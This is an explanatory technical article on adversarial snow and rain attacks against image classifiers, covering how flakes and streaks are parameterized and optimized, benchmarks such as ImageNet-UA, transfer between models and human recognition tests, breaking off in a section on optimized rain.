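# Adversarial Snow and Rain: Attacking Image Classifiers by Optimizing Flakes and Streaks

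## How snow and rain become an attack on an image classifier

An adversarial weather attack draws artificial snowflakes, raindrops or rain streaks onto a digital image so that an image-recognition model gives a wrong answer while a person still recognizes the object. The attacker edits the image file, choosing the position, slant, size and brightness of the flakes or streaks. Researchers have published such attacks since 2019, first against image classifiers and later against models that detect objects, estimate motion or describe pictures in words. The attacks are mainly used to stress-test models on the worst snow an attacker could find, whereas photographs of ordinary bad weather show how models perform in typical snow.

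### Classifiers, losses and adversarial examples

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, scaled here from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). A classifier f turns the grid into one score per class and outputs the class with the highest score. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in most of the experiments, has 1,000 classes.

A loss L(f(x), y) measures how badly the classifier f does on image x with true label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training changes the model's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

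*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang et al., 2019) limits how an attacker may change an image x by defining a perturbation set, which contains every altered version of x that the attacker may produce. If the classifier gets x right, any member of the set that it gets wrong is an adversarial example. In most of the literature, the set contains every image within some small pixel-by-pixel distance of x, but in a weather attack it contains every image that results from drawing permitted snow or rain onto x. The definition of "permitted" therefore matters a good deal.

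### Drawing the particles

A particle is one flake, drop or streak, and the particle layer is all of them together before they are combined with the photograph. A few parameters describe the layer: how many particles there are (density), where they sit, which way they point, how long or large they are, and how bright or opaque they are (intensity). Density and intensity are separate parameters, so a few bright flakes and many faint ones are different attacks, even though raising either parameter makes the snow "heavier".

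Papers parameterize rain differently. *A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes rain with six numbers: intensity, density, length, width, direction and blur. *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception* (Zhai, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020) starts from a sparse field of bright random dots and smears each dot along a line, as a falling drop smears across a photograph while the shutter is open. The dots determine how much rain there is, the smear determines its direction, and weights along each streak determine its brightness. The attacker can therefore adjust every streak separately, which means choosing hundreds or thousands of numbers instead of six.

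The layer R then has to be combined with the image x. There are two usual ways.

- **Addition:** x′ = clip(x + R), where "clip" cuts anything above 1 back to 1.
- **Opacity blending:** x′ = (1 − α)x + αc, where c is the particle's colour and α its opacity at that pixel, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid).

Adding a flake of 0.4 brightens a dark tree pixel from 0.2 to 0.6, but a bright sky pixel at 0.9 rises only to 1.0, where values are clipped. Blending in a light grey flake (c = 0.7, α = 0.5) brightens the tree to 0.45 and darkens the sky to 0.8. White flakes added to a white background therefore nearly vanish, whereas blended flakes can still be visible. *Distracting Downpour* (Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, 2023) implements both methods for optical flow, the task of estimating how each pixel moves between two video frames. It describes added particles as similar to coloured lights and blended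 ones as more solid, and finds that addition disturbed the motion estimates more.

Hu and colleagues use a variant of blending in the first stage of their attack, (1 − w)x + wR, with a single weight w for the whole picture. If the rain layer R is black between the streaks, the blend adds streaks and also dims every pixel they don't touch. At the highest w they allow, 0.7, those pixels keep 30% of their brightness.

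### Random weather and optimized weather

The standard example of random weather is ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built by applying 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's validation images at five severities each. Snow is one of the 15. The software library yamle carries an adapted copy of the code, and the recipe for snow is short:

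1. Draw a random number for every pixel and enlarge the result, so that specks become blobs.
2. Set everything below a threshold to zero. What survives is the flakes.
3. Blur the flakes along one random direction, the same for the whole image.
4. Mix a paler, greyer version of the photograph into the original.
5. Add the flakes, plus a second copy of them turned by 180 degrees, and clip.

Higher severities change several settings together, including the average of the random numbers, the threshold, the blur and the share of paleness (20% at the mildest level, 45% at the harshest), so a severity level does not measure density. The recipe uses no information about the model being tested.

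Random snow still harms accuracy. On clean images, ResNet-50, a deep network often used in tests, makes about 55% as many errors as the older AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich report 78% on snowy images, so its advantage shrinks considerably. They measure the average chance of a right answer over corruptions drawn without regard to the classifier, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst case within a permitted set.

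Worst-case snow can cause far more errors than average snow. Kaufmann and colleagues compared random snow with their own snow attack, which keeps the flakes in place and optimizes their brightness. A ResNet-50 labelled 75.2% of test images correctly without snow, 74.8% with random snow and 3.1% with optimized snow. The random snow was evidently mild compared with the harsher levels of ImageNet-C, so the comparison somewhat overstates the gap. But the attack does not work simply by adding more snow, since in the paper's earlier version, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) show examples in which the flakes became fainter during optimization while the classifier's errors became more confident.

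People handle the attacked images much better than classifiers do. Human raters, choosing from a list of labels, got 90.0% of the snow-attacked images right by majority vote, compared with 95.4% of the clean ones.

Optical flow offers a cleaner comparison because the number of flakes stays the same. Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn (2022), in *Attacking Motion Estimation with Adversarial Snow*, placed 3,000 flakes at random in each scene, then adjusted their positions and transparency to make a network output zero motion. For the network FlowNet2, the average distance between its output and that false target fell from 21.93 to 3.19. The paper describes the random and optimized snow as indistinguishable to a human observer but reports no formal test with viewers. Its numbers don't apply to classifiers, which perform a different task, but the result suggests that the arrangement of the flakes can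 matter a great deal.

### What the attacker solves, and within what limits

Write p for the particle parameters, P for the permitted values and A(x, p) for the procedure that draws the particles onto the image. The attacker wants

max over p in P of L(f(A(x, p)), y),

that is, the permitted snow or rain with the highest loss. Zhai and colleagues state the problem in this form with three limits, one on the share of pixels that may start a streak, one on the parameters of the smear, and one on the streak's brightness weights. In a targeted attack, the kind that Kang and colleagues run, the attacker picks a particular wrong label and *minimizes* the loss for that label instead.

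Limits usually cap the size of the change, as measured by a norm, at a distortion size ε. The table shows how four common norms measure two invented changes to a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels. The first change adds 100 separate flakes of 25 pixels each, which brighten their pixels by 0.6. The second adds faint noise that shifts every pixel by 8/255, or about 0.031.

| Norm | What it measures | 100 flakes | Faint noise |
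|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of values that change | 2,500 | 50,176 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 1,500 | 1,574 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 30 | 7.0 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 0.6 | 0.031 |

The flakes and the noise are about equal in L1 norm, but the noise is twenty times larger in L0 and the flakes are larger in L∞. A common L∞ limit of 8/255 on pixels rules out even a single clearly visible flake.

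Weather attacks mostly avoid this by putting the limit on the particle parameters. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2018) made the general case for this approach, using lighting and object shape. It compared pixel edits with lighting and geometry changes at the same large pixel distance (an L∞ of about 0.82, where 1 would turn black into white). The pixel edits ruined the image, while the lighting and geometry changes still gave a plausible picture.

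Pixel norms and parameter limits differ in other ways too. Moving the 100 flakes in the table to new places, without overlaps or clipping, leaves all four pixel norms unchanged but may completely change the classifier's loss. A parameter limit allows only pictures that the drawing procedure can produce, so the attacker can't make arbitrary patterns but can make much larger changes. With parameter limits, ε also has no common unit. The medium setting in Kaufmann and colleagues' snow attack is an L2 limit of 15 on the variables behind the flakes' brightness. One of the limits in Zhai and colleagues' rain attack is a fraction of the image's pixels, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show which attack is stronger.

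A parameter limit also doesn't guarantee that the object stays recognizable, since a few permitted flakes might cover it. Hu and colleagues penalize images that depart too far from the original, measuring the difference partly by the internal features of a second network. Kaufmann and colleagues checked recognizability by asking people.

### Searching with gradients

An attacker who has full access to the model (a white-box attack) can compute a gradient, which tells how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the default for pixel changes. For particles it runs like this:

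1. Start from a random permitted layer.
2. Draw it onto the image, run the classifier and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the particle parameters.
4. Move the parameters a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
5. If they now break a limit, move them back to the nearest permitted values (the projection).
6. Repeat from step 2, often several dozen times or more.

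(The name says "descent" because the attacker descends on the negative of the loss.)

Weather attacks differ from pixel-noise attacks in step 3. By the chain rule, the gradient is ∂L/∂p = ∂L/∂x′ · ∂x′/∂p. The first factor comes from the classifier, as in any white-box attack. The second comes from the drawing procedure, so the drawn image must change smoothly with the parameters. It naturally does so with brightness. Positions are harder to optimize, because the gradient at a flake's current position gives little information about distant positions where the flake might be more effective.

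PGD finds a local maximum of the loss, which may not be the highest one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which is decent evidence that better maxima are hard to find with gradients. But this evidence covers only small pixel changes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two datasets of small images, and doesn't show whether the loss is equally well behaved as a function of flake positions.

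### Searching without gradients

A black-box attack needs only the model's outputs. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) defines this setting as one where the searcher may evaluate any candidate but learns only its value, and each evaluation adds to the total effort of the search. For an attacker, each evaluation is a query to the model.

Random search is the simplest method worth using. It repeatedly makes a random change to the current layer, such as moving one flake, and keeps the change only if it makes the loss worse for the model. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) used this scheme with square patches of pixels and beat gradient-based attacks in some tests. Random search is also useful because some defences stop PGD by making gradients uninformative, without making the model more robust, and random search doesn't use gradients. Square Attack does need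 the class scores. If the model returns only a label, most changes leave the output the same and the search becomes much harder.

Random search starts each try from the best layer found so far, instead of drawing many layers independently and keeping the most damaging one. Independent draws work poorly when there are many parameters. Kaufmann and colleagues tried a randomized grid search with 1,000 tries per image, and accuracy averaged over their eight main attacks was 74.1%, compared with 7.2% when they used gradients.

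Evolutionary search works with a population of candidates. Hu and colleagues use CMA-ES, the method described in Hansen's tutorial, for rain. In each round, CMA-ES draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution over the parameters and ranks them by the objective. It then shifts the centre of the distribution toward the best candidates and reshapes its spread so that later ones fall along directions that have improved the objective. CMA-ES can handle rugged objectives with jumps in them, but it has to estimate how every pair of parameters varies together. This is easy for six rain parameters and awkward for the brightness of 1,000 separate flakes, which form about half a million pairs. The choice of parameters and the choice of search method therefore tend to go together.

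### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimum over the model's weights θ of a maximum over permitted perturbations. With particle parameters in place of pixel changes, it becomes

min over θ of the average, over training images (x, y), of [ max over p in P of L(f_θ(A(x, p)), y) ].

The trainer runs an attack such as PGD on each batch of images, updates the model's weights using the attacked images, and repeats with new attacks on the updated model. The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still labels correctly under attack. For small pixel changes on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% against their strongest attack. This is far from solving the problem, but much better than ordinary training achieves.

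If the inner maximum is small for every training image, no permitted perturbation of those images can cause a high loss. But a model trained against at most 100 faint flakes may still have a high loss for 200 flakes, brighter flakes, or rain, because the formula doesn't cover those cases.

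## Snow with fixed flakes and optimized brightness

Kaufmann and colleagues built a benchmark called ImageNet-UA (UA stands for "unforeseen adversaries") to measure how well models withstand attacks they did not train on. They wrote nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new, and chose eight as the core of the benchmark. Snow is one of the eight. Others warp the picture, break it into coarse blocks, overlay coloured polygons or imitate wood grain. Defenders may not train on any of the eight, and they must let the attacker compute gradients, which excludes defences that only hide gradients.

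### How the attack draws and changes the snow

The snow starts as a grid of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each non-zero entry becomes one flake. A small filter, which is in effect a picture of a single flake, slides over the grid and leaves a copy of itself at every non-zero entry, scaled by the value of that entry. If flake i sits at position u_i with value δ_i, and k is the filter, then the particle layer at pixel u is

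R(u) = Σ_i δ_i k(u − u_i).

The attacker changes only the values δ_i, using projected gradient descent:

1. Scatter the non-zero entries over the grid and give each a random starting value.
2. Take 100 gradient steps of size 0.1 on the values, redrawing the snow each time.
3. After each step, if the L2 norm of all the values together exceeds the limit ε, shrink them all by the same factor until it equals ε.

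The limit is 10 for low distortion, 15 for medium and 25 for high. For the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, Kaufmann and colleagues use 20 steps of size 0.2 and limits of 3, 4 and 5.

An L2 limit lets the attacker make some flakes brighter by dimming others. Suppose there are 900 flakes (an invented number) and ε is 15, so the squares of the brightness values can add up to at most 225. The attacker can set all 900 flakes to 0.5, or set 225 of them to 1 and remove the rest. The limit applies to the values themselves, not to how far they move from their random start, so it caps the snow as a whole.

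The gradient for each flake's value has a simple form:

∂L/∂δ_i = Σ_u k(u − u_i) ∂L/∂R(u).

The gradient of the loss with respect to a flake's brightness is a weighted sum of the gradients at the pixels under the flake. Each flake can only brighten or fade as a whole. If brightening the left half of a flake and darkening the right half would both raise the loss, the two effects cancel and the flake stays roughly as it was. An attacker who edits single pixels could make both changes. The snow attacker can only use the combined effect over each flake, and the flakes are placed at random, so it's not obvious in advance that this attack should work well.

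In all three main versions of the paper, the attacker optimizes the brightness of the flakes but not their location. The versions differ on whether the attacker also chooses the direction, or slant, of the snow. In the 2019 version, the attacker optimizes the brightness of each flake. The 2020 version lists direction as well as intensity, with the flakes at random locations. In the 2023 version, which the steps above follow, direction is a property of the filter, and the attacker optimizes only the non-zero entries of the grid.

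The meaning of ε changed too. Kang and colleagues' code for the 2019 version lists six distortion sizes for snow, from 0.0625 to 8. In the 2020 version, the range of the optimized variables did not depend on ε, so ε presumably set how strongly the finished snow was applied to the image. In 2023, ε became a limit on the variables themselves. The old and new results therefore can't be compared by ε, even at values as close as 8 and 10.

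### Three ways to score a model: ATA, UAR and UA2

A model's accuracy under attack is hard to interpret without knowing what accuracy is achievable. Labeling 30% of snowy images correctly is poor if a well-prepared model could reach 80%, but very good if no model gets above 35%. The first version of the benchmark therefore used a reference value, ATA(A, ε), which is the best accuracy that adversarially trained models achieved against attack A at size ε. It roughly estimates how well a model can do when its developers know the attack in advance.

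The score for a model M, called UAR (short for unforeseen adversarial robustness), is then

UAR(A, M) = [Acc(A, ε₁, M) + … + Acc(A, ε₆, M)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)],

where Acc is the model's accuracy under attack and ε₁ to ε₆ are the six distortion sizes. Kang and colleagues calibrated the sizes so that the ATA values for each attack roughly match those for pixel noise of geometrically increasing strength. They used ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100, a subset that contains every tenth ImageNet class.

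UAR scores are usually multiplied by 100. Kang and colleagues measured a snow UAR of 11.9 for an ordinary ResNet-50. Since the ATA values for snow average about 68%, the network's accuracy under attack averaged about 8%.

UAR's weakness is that it first requires training many models against every attack. The reference also depends on the network used to set it, so a much larger model could in principle score above 100.

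The 2023 version dropped the reference and used a plain average, UA2, for "unforeseen adversarial accuracy":

UA2(f) = (1/8) Σ_A Acc(A, ε_A, f),

with the sum running over the eight core attacks, each at one distortion size. There are low, medium and high versions, and the results below use the medium one unless stated otherwise. UA2 is much cheaper to compute, but a respectable average can hide a collapse on a single attack. ConvNeXt-V2-huge, a large convolutional network, has a UA2 of 17.7% and a snow accuracy of 0.7%.

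### Random snow does almost nothing

Kaufmann and colleagues measured a drop in ResNet-50's accuracy from 74.8% with random snow to 3.1% with optimized snow. They found similar drops when they tested three other networks on 1,000 test images. ViT-small, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), classified 78.5% of the images correctly without snow, 78.6% with random snow and 0.8% with snow optimized against it. For ConvNeXt-V2-tiny, the three figures were 82.1%, 81.4% and 0.6%. Optimized snow cut the accuracy of Swin-small, a transformer adversarially trained against pixel noise, from 71.1% to 3.4%, while random snow barely changed it.

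Almost all the damage from snow comes from optimizing the brightness values. Optimization matters much less for Kaleidoscope, the attack in the benchmark that overlays coloured polygons. Kaleidoscope reduces ResNet-50's accuracy to 6.3% when the polygons' colours and borders are random and to 4.3% after optimization, so most of its damage comes from the presence of the polygons.

The comparison doesn't show whether the optimized snow was also heavier than the random snow. Both are subject to the same limit, but optimization might push the values closer to it than the random starting values are. Kaufmann and colleagues report accuracy for both kinds of snow but not total brightness. Shuffling the optimized values among the flakes would be a good control, because it keeps the amount of snow constant and destroys only the pattern. If accuracy stayed high after shuffling, the pattern would be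 responsible for the lower accuracy under optimized snow.

A model's accuracy under random perturbations is also a bad guide to its accuracy under optimized ones. Kaufmann and colleagues checked this over all eight core attacks together:

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Accuracy, random versions | Accuracy, optimized versions | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2% | 1.6% | 76.7 |
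| AugMix | 59.1% | 3.5% | 65.7 |
| Adversarial, L2 pixel noise | 43.2% | 13.9% | 89.0 |

AugMix is a training method that mixes random edits of each training image. The adversarially trained network does worst of the three on both random tests but best by far on the optimized one. A developer who picked a model by its performance in random weather would have picked AugMix, whose worst-case accuracy is about ten points lower than the adversarially trained network's.

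These averages cover all eight attacks, so they don't prove that the ranking flips for snow alone. But a 2022 workshop paper, *Evaluating Worst Case Adversarial Weather Perturbations Robustness*, reached a compatible conclusion about weather. It compared several robust training methods using physics simulators for rain and snow, and argued that existing evaluations were too optimistic, partly because tests on random perturbations are "uninformative of the worst case".

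### Two figures for the same network

Under optimized snow, ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 0.1% in Kaufmann and colleagues' main results table but 3.1% in their comparison on 1,000 images. Both results are for an ordinary ResNet-50 under a white-box attack. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but some possible explanations can be ruled out.

Chance in the selection of images does not explain the difference. If the true accuracy were 0.1%, the network should have classified about one of the 1,000 sampled images correctly, but it classified 31 correctly. Clean accuracy was also about the same in both evaluations (76.1% and 75.2%), so the sample wasn't unusually easy. The attack's random starting values don't explain the difference either. When Kaufmann and colleagues repeated the evaluation with different random seeds, this network's UA2 had a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points.

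The gap isn't specific to snow. Most of the other attacks were weaker in the smaller experiment as well:

- Gabor, which covers the image with stripy noise, left 30.4% accuracy instead of 0.9%.
- Wood left 30.8% instead of 6.3%.
- Elastic, the warping attack, left 22.2% instead of 4.4%.

So the settings probably differed between the two experiments. The smaller experiment may have used fewer optimization steps, but that alone wouldn't explain why the noise-trained Swin-small kept only 3.4% under snow there, when two other networks trained against pixel noise of the same size kept 27% and 30% in the main table. Weaker optimization should have left Swin-small with more. Either Swin-small is unusually fragile or more than one setting changed. It is safest to compare numbers only within one experiment. The contrast between random and optimized snow holds either way, since it holds even with 3.1%,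 the weaker of the two results for the attack.

### Why fainter snow can be worse

In Kang and colleagues' examples, some flakes faded during optimization while the classifier grew more confident in the wrong answer. The formula for the gradient shows why fading a flake can strengthen the attack, even though a fainter flake hides less of the object.

Suppose three flakes all start with a brightness of 0.5, and the loss changes linearly with the brightness of each. Per unit of brightness, the first flake raises the loss by 2, the second lowers it by 1 and the third lowers it by 3. (A flake can lower the loss if it lands where a bright spot looks like part of the object.) The attacker turns the first flake up to 1 and the other two down to 0. Total brightness falls from 1.5 to 1.0, and the loss rises by 1 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 3. Turning all three flakes up to 1 instead would make the snow heavier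 but help the classifier, because the loss would fall by 1.

A real network isn't linear over such large changes, and a real attack has many more flakes. But the signs of the gradients should still be mixed when flakes land at random, so roughly speaking, the attacker gains by removing some flakes as well as brightening others, and would do worse if limited to adding snow.

If a stress test measures the severity of snow by its total brightness, or by how much of the picture it covers, the most damaging image may have moderate severity. A tester who raises the severity of random snow until the classifier fails does not find that image.

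However, the only evidence for fading is a few example images, with no count of how often flakes faded over a whole test set. A picture that looks fainter overall may also contain a few flakes that got brighter, and those could be the ones that matter. The 2023 version limits the variables differently, so it might not show the same tendency.

### Snow optimized against a different model

A black-box attacker can also optimize the snow against a different model and hope that it transfers to the target. The table gives accuracy in percent on 1,000 images, from an experiment by Kaufmann and colleagues. Each column is a model that labels the images, and the lower rows give the model the attacker used to optimize the snow.

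| Snow | ResNet-50 | ViT-small | ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | Swin-small (noise-trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 78.5 | 82.1 | 71.1 |
| Random | 74.8 | 78.6 | 81.4 | 71.7 |
| Optimized against ResNet-50 | 3.1 | 55.5 | 65.2 | 48.4 |
| Optimized against ViT-small | 38.1 | 0.8 | 65.1 | 48.0 |
| Optimized against ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 32.1 | 50.2 | 0.6 | 45.0 |
| Optimized against Swin-small | 29.2 | 44.2 | 63.6 | 3.4 |

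Snow made for ResNet-50 costs ViT-small 23 percentage points, about 29% of the images it would otherwise get right. This is far from the near-total failure of a white-box attack, but it's a lot compared with random snow, which costs nothing. The two networks have very different designs, so the harmful brightness values must exploit something that the models share. (The caveat about total brightness applies here too. If optimized snow is simply heavier, some of the transfer is just the effect of more snow.)

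Faint pixel noise optimized against ResNet-50 transfers much less well, and leaves ViT-small at 73.1%. One plausible reason is the averaging described earlier. A flake can't reproduce the pixel-by-pixel pattern of one network's gradient, so the attacker has to rely on coarser features, which other networks are more likely to use too. However, the snow is also more visible than the noise, and that alone may make it transfer better.

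How well the snow transfers depends on both the network it was made for and the network it is used against. ConvNeXt-V2-tiny never falls below 63% under snow made for another network, while ResNet-50 always loses at least 37 points. Snow made for Swin-small, the only network in the group with adversarial training, is the best for attacking an unknown model, since it harms each of the other three networks more than snow from any other outside source. Because only one network was adversarially trained, it's impossible to tell whether its training or its architecture made the difference.

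Snow optimized on another model gives an attacker without access to the target's gradients a decent start, but it doesn't work reliably. Keeping the weights secret helps a defender, though an attacker with a public model can still cause a large loss of accuracy.

### Larger models and more training data

ResNet-50 dates from 2015, so its collapse could just reflect its age. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested networks that were new in 2023. These had no adversarial training, and optimized snow at medium distortion gave the following results:

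| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under optimized snow |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 78.6% | 3.0% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | 86.3% | 0.7% |
| Swin-base | 85.3% | 4.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, extra training data | 87.3% | 4.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 14.2% |

Training with CutMix, which pastes pieces of one training photograph into another, brought the old ResNet-50 to 3.0% accuracy under snow, ahead of ConvNeXt-V2-huge. The large ConvNeXt also beat ConvNeXt-V2-huge, possibly because of its extra training data, a bigger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. Within the ConvNeXt-V2 family, snow accuracy improves with size, but Kaufmann and colleagues found diminishing returns to scale over the attacks as a whole. Even the noise-trained networks, which do better, get fewer than a third of the snowy images right.

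Snow is one of the harder of the eight attacks for these models. The two ConvNeXt networks and Swin-base did worse only on the JPEG attack, and DINOv2 did no worse on any other attack. DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels on a very large collection of images, had the best UA2 in the benchmark, at 27.7%.

DINOv2's 14.2% accuracy on snow probably overstates its robustness, however. DINOv2 also kept 15.3% accuracy under the standard attack with pixel noise of size 4/255. Kaufmann and colleagues then tried stronger methods from AutoAttack, a set of attacks that adjust their own step sizes and try particular wrong labels. A single improved attack reduced DINOv2's accuracy to 0.8%, and adding the targeted version reduced it to 0.0%. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 fell only from 38.9% to 33.8% under the same attacks. So most of DINOv2's apparent robustness to pixel noise came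 from the standard attack's optimizer getting stuck.

The snow attack uses the same kind of optimizer, with a fixed step size, so it probably gets stuck on DINOv2 as well. It also draws the flake positions only once. An attacker who redrew them several times and kept the most damaging result could only lower the accuracy further. ResNet-50's accuracy can't fall any further, but an accuracy of 14.2% still can. Reported accuracies under this attack are best read as upper limits on a model's accuracy against a stronger attacker.

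The earlier version of the benchmark, which has its own scale, shows similar effects of data and augmentation. Kang and colleagues found that AugMix raised the snow UAR of a ResNet-50 from 11.9 to 24.7, with no loss of clean accuracy. Training a larger network, ResNeXt-101, on about a billion images raised its UAR from 12.4 to 20.3. Altering the training images with AugMix takes little computation, but it helped more than adding far more data, at least for these two networks.

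### Can people still recognize the objects?

Kaufmann and colleagues ran a human test with medium distortion and four raters per image. Raters got 90.0% of the snowy images and 95.4% of the clean ones right. They knew that one label on their list was correct, could look up unfamiliar names, and could mark an image as too corrupted to judge.

Raters chose "corrupted" for 3.2% of the snowy images, and another 6.8% had other outcomes, mostly wrong labels. For clean images, the figures were 4.2% and 0.4%, so snow did cause some mistakes. Of the eight core attacks, only Glitch, which shifts the colours of horizontal bands, scored lower (80.2%). Raters marked clean images as corrupted more often than snowy ones, so they evidently didn't use that option consistently. A difference of a few points in either direction may mean little.

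The human figures aren't directly comparable with the classifiers' either. The raters picked from a short list, which is easier than choosing among 1,000 classes, and the images came from a subset of 200 classes. It is fairer to compare the drop in accuracy within each test. Snow lowered the raters' accuracy by 5.4 percentage points and ResNet-50's by about 76 in the main results, a difference too large for the easier task to plausibly explain.

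The raters did not view images with snow at the high setting (ε = 25). A classifier's failure at this setting is weaker evidence of a flaw, because some objects may be hard for anyone to make out.

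## Rain streaks with optimized brightness, direction and length

The snow attack adjusts one number for each flake, its brightness. The rain attack by Zhai and colleagues, published in 2020 and revised in 2022, can change the slant and length of all the streaks together and vary the brightness along each streak. They also tried to rule out the possibility that optimized rain works only because there is more of it, by comparing it with ordinary rain that covers the same area.

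### How dots become streaks

To smear its random dots into streaks, the attack starts from a seed image Z, which holds the dots on a black background. It makes N copies of Z, shifts each copy a little further than the one before, and adds them up with weights. The rain at pixel p is then

R(p) = Σ_i k_i(p) · Z(p − iθ/N), with i running from 1 to N.

The translation θ is the total movement of a drop during the exposure, and the weights k_1(p) to k_N(p) are the kernel at pixel p. The formula uses N points back along the path of a falling drop, and a seed at any of them brightens the pixel by the seed's value times the matching weight.

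*Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses the same construction for motion blur, but the attacker shifts and sums the photograph itself, after splitting it into object and background. There, θ is a fraction of the image's size, so on an image of 299 by 299 pixels a θ of (0.01, 0.05) means about 3 pixels across and 15 down. With N = 15, each copy sits one pixel lower and 0.2 pixels further to the side than the last, so a single dot becomes a solid streak about 15 pixels long.

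A dot shifted by 0.2 pixels falls between two pixel columns, so the drawing procedure splits it between them. If the dot has brightness 0.8, one column gets 0.64 and the next gets 0.16. This interpolation makes the picture change smoothly with θ.

The weights then shape the streak. If they fall steadily from 1 to 0, the streak fades out toward one end. If they are zero everywhere except in the middle, only a short dash remains. So the attacker can use the weights to shorten individual streaks, even though they all share the same θ.

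### Three factors and their limits

| Factor | What it controls | What the limit restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Seed image Z | number of streaks, their starting points and basic brightness | share of pixels that may hold a seed |
| Translation θ | slant and length of all streaks | size of the shift |
| Kernels K | brightness at each point along each streak | size of the weights |

The density limits Z. A 299 by 299 image has 89,401 pixels, so a density of 0.001 gives about 89 seeds and a density of 0.005 about 447. Each seed becomes a streak, so the share of the image covered is larger than the density. If each seed makes 15 copies (the kernel size in Guo and colleagues' main blur experiments) and each copy lights one pixel, 89 seeds cover about 1.5% of the image and 447 seeds about 7.5%, less any overlap.

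On the same assumptions, the attacker at the lower density chooses 1,335 weights, 89 seed values and the two numbers in θ. At the higher density, the total is over 7,000. Some of these choices are redundant, because a seed's value and its weights are always multiplied together, so doubling the seed and halving its weights leaves the rain unchanged. But most are not, and they let the attacker vary brightness within a streak, for example by raising the weights in the upper half and lowering those in the lower half. The snow attack can't do this, because each flake can only brighten or fade as a whole.

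### Do the streaks move?

The seeds mostly stay at their random starting positions while the attack changes their values. A useless seed can fade to nothing, but it can't move to a better position.

The formula does contain information about better places. The gradient of the loss with respect to Z at some pixel u is

∂L/∂Z(u) = Σ_i k_i(u + iθ/N) · ∂L/∂R(u + iθ/N),

the sum of the pixel gradients along the streak that would start at u. An attacker can compute this for empty pixels as well as for seeds (given weights for the streaks that would start there), and it estimates how much a new streak would help. But acting on it everywhere would put a value on nearly every pixel in a single step, and the result would no longer be sparse rain. One could imagine a version that repeatedly swaps the least useful seed for the most promising empty pixel. It would keep the density fixed, and should be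 a stronger attack than the one Zhai and colleagues ran.

Changing θ does move the streaks, but only by pivoting each one around its own seed, all by the same angle. Copy i shifts by i/N of the change, so the end near the seed hardly moves and the far end moves most. If θ goes from 3 pixels right to 3 pixels left, with the same fall and N = 15, the last copy moves 6 pixels and the first moves 0.4. A slant that moves one streak onto a sensitive part of the object may move another off it, and the gradient for θ sums these gains and losses.

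The gradient for θ is as local as the gradient for a flake's position. Guo and colleagues compute it through a spatial transformer, which shifts an image by interpolating between neighbouring pixels, so it reflects only the effect of moving a streak by a fraction of a pixel. Schmalfuss and colleagues later made the particles' positions adjustable, using a renderer that passes gradients back to them.

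### The 20-step loop

The attack follows the same loop as projected gradient descent, with 20 steps per image. It starts from randomly scattered seeds, and each step updates the seed values, θ and the kernels together while keeping them within their limits.

For the update itself, Zhai and colleagues use an existing method called MI-FGSM, which Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, designed for pixel noise. It keeps a running total m of past gradients, and uses only the sign of that total to update a variable v:

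m ← μm + ∇L/‖∇L‖₁, then v ← v + α · sign(m).

μ sets how much of the old total is kept, and α is the step size. Suppose μ = 1 and the scaled gradient for one kernel weight is +0.3, then −0.1, then +0.2. The running total is 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, so the weight goes up three times. Without momentum, it would go up, down and up again, ending one step from where it started.

Because the update uses only the sign of each gradient, a weight with a tiny gradient moves as far in one step as a weight with a huge one. Over 20 steps, weights whose gradients keep the same sign move far, and many may end up at zero or at their upper limit. The effect on total brightness depends on where the weights start. If they start in the middle of the permitted range and half rise while half fall, the total stays about the same. If they start near zero, they have almost no room to fall, so the total can only really increase.

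### Optimized rain against ordinary rain

The main test uses Inception v3, a convolutional network, and 1,000 images from a 2017 competition. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that the organizers collected pictures that were not in any public dataset, labelled them with an ImageNet classifier and then checked the labels by hand. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), which uses the same images, gives their size as 299 by 299 pixels with three colour channels.

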